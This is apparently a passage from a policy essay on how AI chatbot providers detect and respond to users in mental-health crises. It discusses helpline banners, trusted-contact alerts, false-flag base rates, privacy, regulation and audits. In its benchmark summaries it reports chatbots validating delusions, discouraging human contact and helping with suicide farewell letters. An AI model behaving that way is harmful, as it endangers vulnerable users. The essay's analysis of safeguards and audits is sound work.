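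The findings on mood are weaker. Depression scores fell during the week of chatting in two of the vulnerable groups, but no comparison group went without a chatbot, and people who start with high scores often improve anyway. Deng and colleagues also report that scores in the group of ten rose again after the chatting stopped. They give a p-value of 0.040, but the test statistic printed beside it, 1.05, corresponds to about 0.29, so the rise may be due to chance.

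The proposed safeguards are still worth considering. New users could choose a reason for using the app, and the service could then show some of them fewer high-risk characters and more mentors. During use, the provider could track how long flagged content lasts and whether self-harm keeps coming up, and offer support when the user leaves. The provider wouldn't have to diagnose anyone. But a user who selects "loneliness" has still told a company something private, and if the app then hides romantic characters from her, it treats her as a member of a group.

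### What providers do when a conversation suggests danger

In Claude's consumer app, a detector separate from the chatbot looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the app then shows a banner with helplines and a link to a safety-planning tool. The user can dismiss the banner for about two hours. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the detector also reacts to people who are worried about someone else and to fiction centred on suicide. The company says it would rather offer unneeded help than miss someone who needs it.

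ChatGPT can also carry warnings from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Such a note could help ChatGPT understand why the boy wants to hide marks on his arms, which a chatbot without memory would miss.

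In OpenAI's tests of cases spanning several conversations, the share of safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 39%. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, which suggests that some contained mistakes.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stronger measure that adults can turn on. The user nominates another adult, who has to accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they also find a serious risk, the contact receives a brief message without details of the chat.

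None of these measures is designed for delusions. OpenAI has addressed delusions mainly by training its models to reply better, as in the GPT-5 update of October 2025. Under the scoring criteria in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a good reply neither validates the delusion nor labels the user as delusional. If a man writes that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot can say that he sounds frightened, but it shouldn't agree with him or call him paranoid.

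### How well the safeguards work

The newest general-purpose models handle obvious crises much better than their predecessors. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

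Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated a crisis as a writing task. It might help with a farewell letter, or with a story about suicide whose details suggested that the user was writing about himself.

*DelusionEval* (2026) is less encouraging. It used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that newer models, larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently better. The two results are compatible, because models can improve greatly over several years even if some new ones do worse than those they replace.

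Companion apps did much worse in a study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the research organisation FAR.AI. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had a language model play six invented people with either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. It held 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with products that anyone can use. GPT-5.4 then counted harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact:

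| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

The worst results came from conversations between an elderly widow with a suicide plan and a Character.AI character called "Bully Cheerleader", which contained an average of 33 instances of harmful behaviour. Six experts reviewed the study's definitions of harm, but not GPT-5.4's scoring of the conversations. Moderate scoring errors would still probably not erase gaps this wide.

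A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The models often met every criterion for recognising a crisis, but in 35.3% of those cases they missed a required step, such as naming the right crisis service.

Products for teenagers have problems too. The child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026). An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back, but Claude's consumer app is only for adults.

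### Why most flags for a rare state are wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose an invented detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the users who are in danger. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flags that are right also depends on the prevalence, which is the proportion of users in danger:

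share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent was 0.15% of users in a given week. The table compares a state that rare with a lasting trait that 10% of users have:

| In 1,000,000 users | State present in 0.15% | Trait present in 10% |
|---|---|---|
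| Users who have it | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 90,000 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 9,000 |
| Missed users | 150 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 91% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but most flags for the state are wrong because there are many more people to flag by mistake.

A correct flag for a trait, such as a history of depression, shows only that the user has that trait. Most people with a history of depression are in no danger while they ask for a recipe, so the 91% figure alone is not enough reason to detect traits.

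False flags also build up. If the detector checks every user weekly and its errors are independent, a user who is never in danger has a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and nurses.

### Matching the response to the certainty of a flag

For the rare state, the detector produces about 7.4 false flags for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a correctly flagged user more than 7.4 times as much as it harms a wrongly flagged one. A helpline banner may pass this test easily, since a wrongly flagged user can dismiss it in a second and someone in danger might make a call that saves their life. Excluding flagged users almost certainly fails the test, because nearly 10,000 people would lose the product by mistake and the 1,350 in danger might lose the only place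 where they had mentioned their plans.

| Response | Cost of a false flag | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply | The user answers an extra question | Low |
| A helpline banner | The user dismisses it | Low |
| An alert to a chosen contact | A friend worries, and the user loses some privacy | High, after human review |
| Exclusion | The user loses the product | Very high, and even a correct flag may not justify it |

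Human review can make a stronger response reasonable. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of the false flags and keep 90% of the correct ones. About 1,215 correct flags and 500 false ones would remain, making 71% correct. But if each review takes five minutes, checking the 11,335 weekly flags per million users would take about 24 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so checking the flags for all of them would take about 24,000 reviewers. A small team can manage only if it receives far fewer cases, which is easier when alerts are voluntary and reserved for serious concerns.

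Mild responses also have drawbacks. People who often see an irrelevant banner may stop reading it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots' judgements with those of 50 clinicians on 112 invented cases. The chatbots recognised most emergencies but often overestimated the seriousness of less urgent cases. A widow who mentions missing her husband and gets a suicide helpline may feel that nobody is listening.

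When a flag is uncertain, the best response is often one that would also suit a healthy user. If the manic woman asks for help with her loan, the chatbot can work out the repayments and suggest that she wait a week before signing. The same advice would do little harm to a user who was merely enthusiastic.

### What monitoring costs the user

To notice danger, a provider has to analyse private conversations, including those of the 998,500 users in the example who are not in danger. Xu and colleagues propose that a system infer no more about the user than it needs for its reply, and that its assessment expire when the situation ends. For example, a chatbot can refuse to confirm a persecutory belief without recording that the user has psychosis.

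This conflicts with their proposal that providers detect growing attachment, which shows only across many conversations. If the system forgets everything between conversations, it can't detect that the man who talked to it for a few minutes a day in January talks to it for five hours a day in June. A count of hours would reveal the change and be less intrusive than a written note about his state of mind. But it wouldn't show his sister's unanswered calls, and a happy novelist might have the same count.

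Users may also hide what they feel. If the boy learns that mentioning self-harm ends the conversation or alerts his mother, he may stop mentioning it. Suppose half of the users the hypothetical detector would have caught do the same. Correct flags fall from 1,350 to 675 while false flags stay at 9,985, so only 6% of flags are correct. A banner that users can dismiss gives them less reason to hide their feelings, which is another argument for mild responses.

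Strict safeguards may push people towards other products. Xu and colleagues expect some users to move to role-play communities or downloadable models, where the original provider can't protect them, but they don't measure how many would. Switching could expose users to more harm. In the Singapore test, Replika had four to five times as many seriously harmful conversations as GPT-5.5.

An adult may not want a chatbot to protect her. Xu and colleagues would let users dispute the system's assessment and would treat what they say about themselves as evidence. This works well for the widow, who can explain that she is sad but in no danger. The manic woman would also say she is in no danger. The system could respect that by dropping the subject of her health, while still declining to call the loan a brilliant idea.

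### A duty within a tier

Situation-based protection changes the safeguards from one message to the next, so it doesn't really classify AI systems. The law still has to specify which providers must have these safeguards. The same duty can then lead to different treatment for the boy and the commuter.

China's rules on human-like AI apply only to systems with certain purposes, but what a provider must do under them depends on the user's state. The final version appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules cover systems designed for sustained emotional engagement and exclude tools for work, education and customer service. Providers must identify signs of emotional distress and intervene in a crisis, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services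 and emotional interaction*.

An earlier draft went further by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence "so long as user privacy is protected" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Providers would have had to work out for themselves how to do both.

The American state laws that require chatbots to refer suicidal users to help have a similar structure. The EU could add such a duty without classifying companion chatbots as high-risk, because Article 50 of the AI Act already imposes transparency duties on systems in any tier. A duty to respond safely to signs of distress could also apply regardless of tier and cover the general-purpose assistant that the widow uses, but it would need new legislation.

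If this duty protected the boy as well as the high-risk duties would, placing the chatbot in the low tier would no longer be a mistake in his case. A regulator would have to check whether the safeguards work that well.

### Auditing safeguards without reading conversations

Liao and colleagues tested live products with invented users, without needing the companies' help or any real person's messages. A regulator could start the same way and repeat the tests after major updates, using unpublished scripts so that providers couldn't prepare for them. If a chatbot responded safely in all of 300 representative simulated crises, the regulator could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate in such cases was below about 1%.

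The audit should include ordinary users too, or a provider could pass by showing everyone a helpline. It should also test the app that people use. Transluce found that, apart from their banners with crisis resources, consumer chatbots were generally no safer than the same companies' models accessed through developer interfaces.

Providers could report monthly totals, such as the number of flags, banners, reviews and alerts. A regulator could use these to check whether the live detector performs as it did in the tests. With the sensitivity and specificity in the invented example, the detector should flag about 1.1% of users. If the provider reported 0.3%, the regulator should ask why, since false flags alone should be about 1%. The live detector might be set in a way that misses more people, or the test conversations might not resemble real ones.

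Outside researchers can sometimes work with anonymised data. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce information about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, and Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce also published a privacy-preserving dataset on this kind of chatbot use and a template of its legal agreements with the companies. A regulator could require similar access instead of relying on companies to volunteer it.

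These methods suit sudden crises better than slow harm. OpenAI notes that most evaluations of AI in mental health have focused on emergencies. A 20-turn simulation can test how a chatbot responds when somebody announces a suicide plan, but it can't reproduce the months in which the man stopped answering his sister's calls. Finding out whether a safeguard helps people like him would require the same repeated surveys as detecting the harm.
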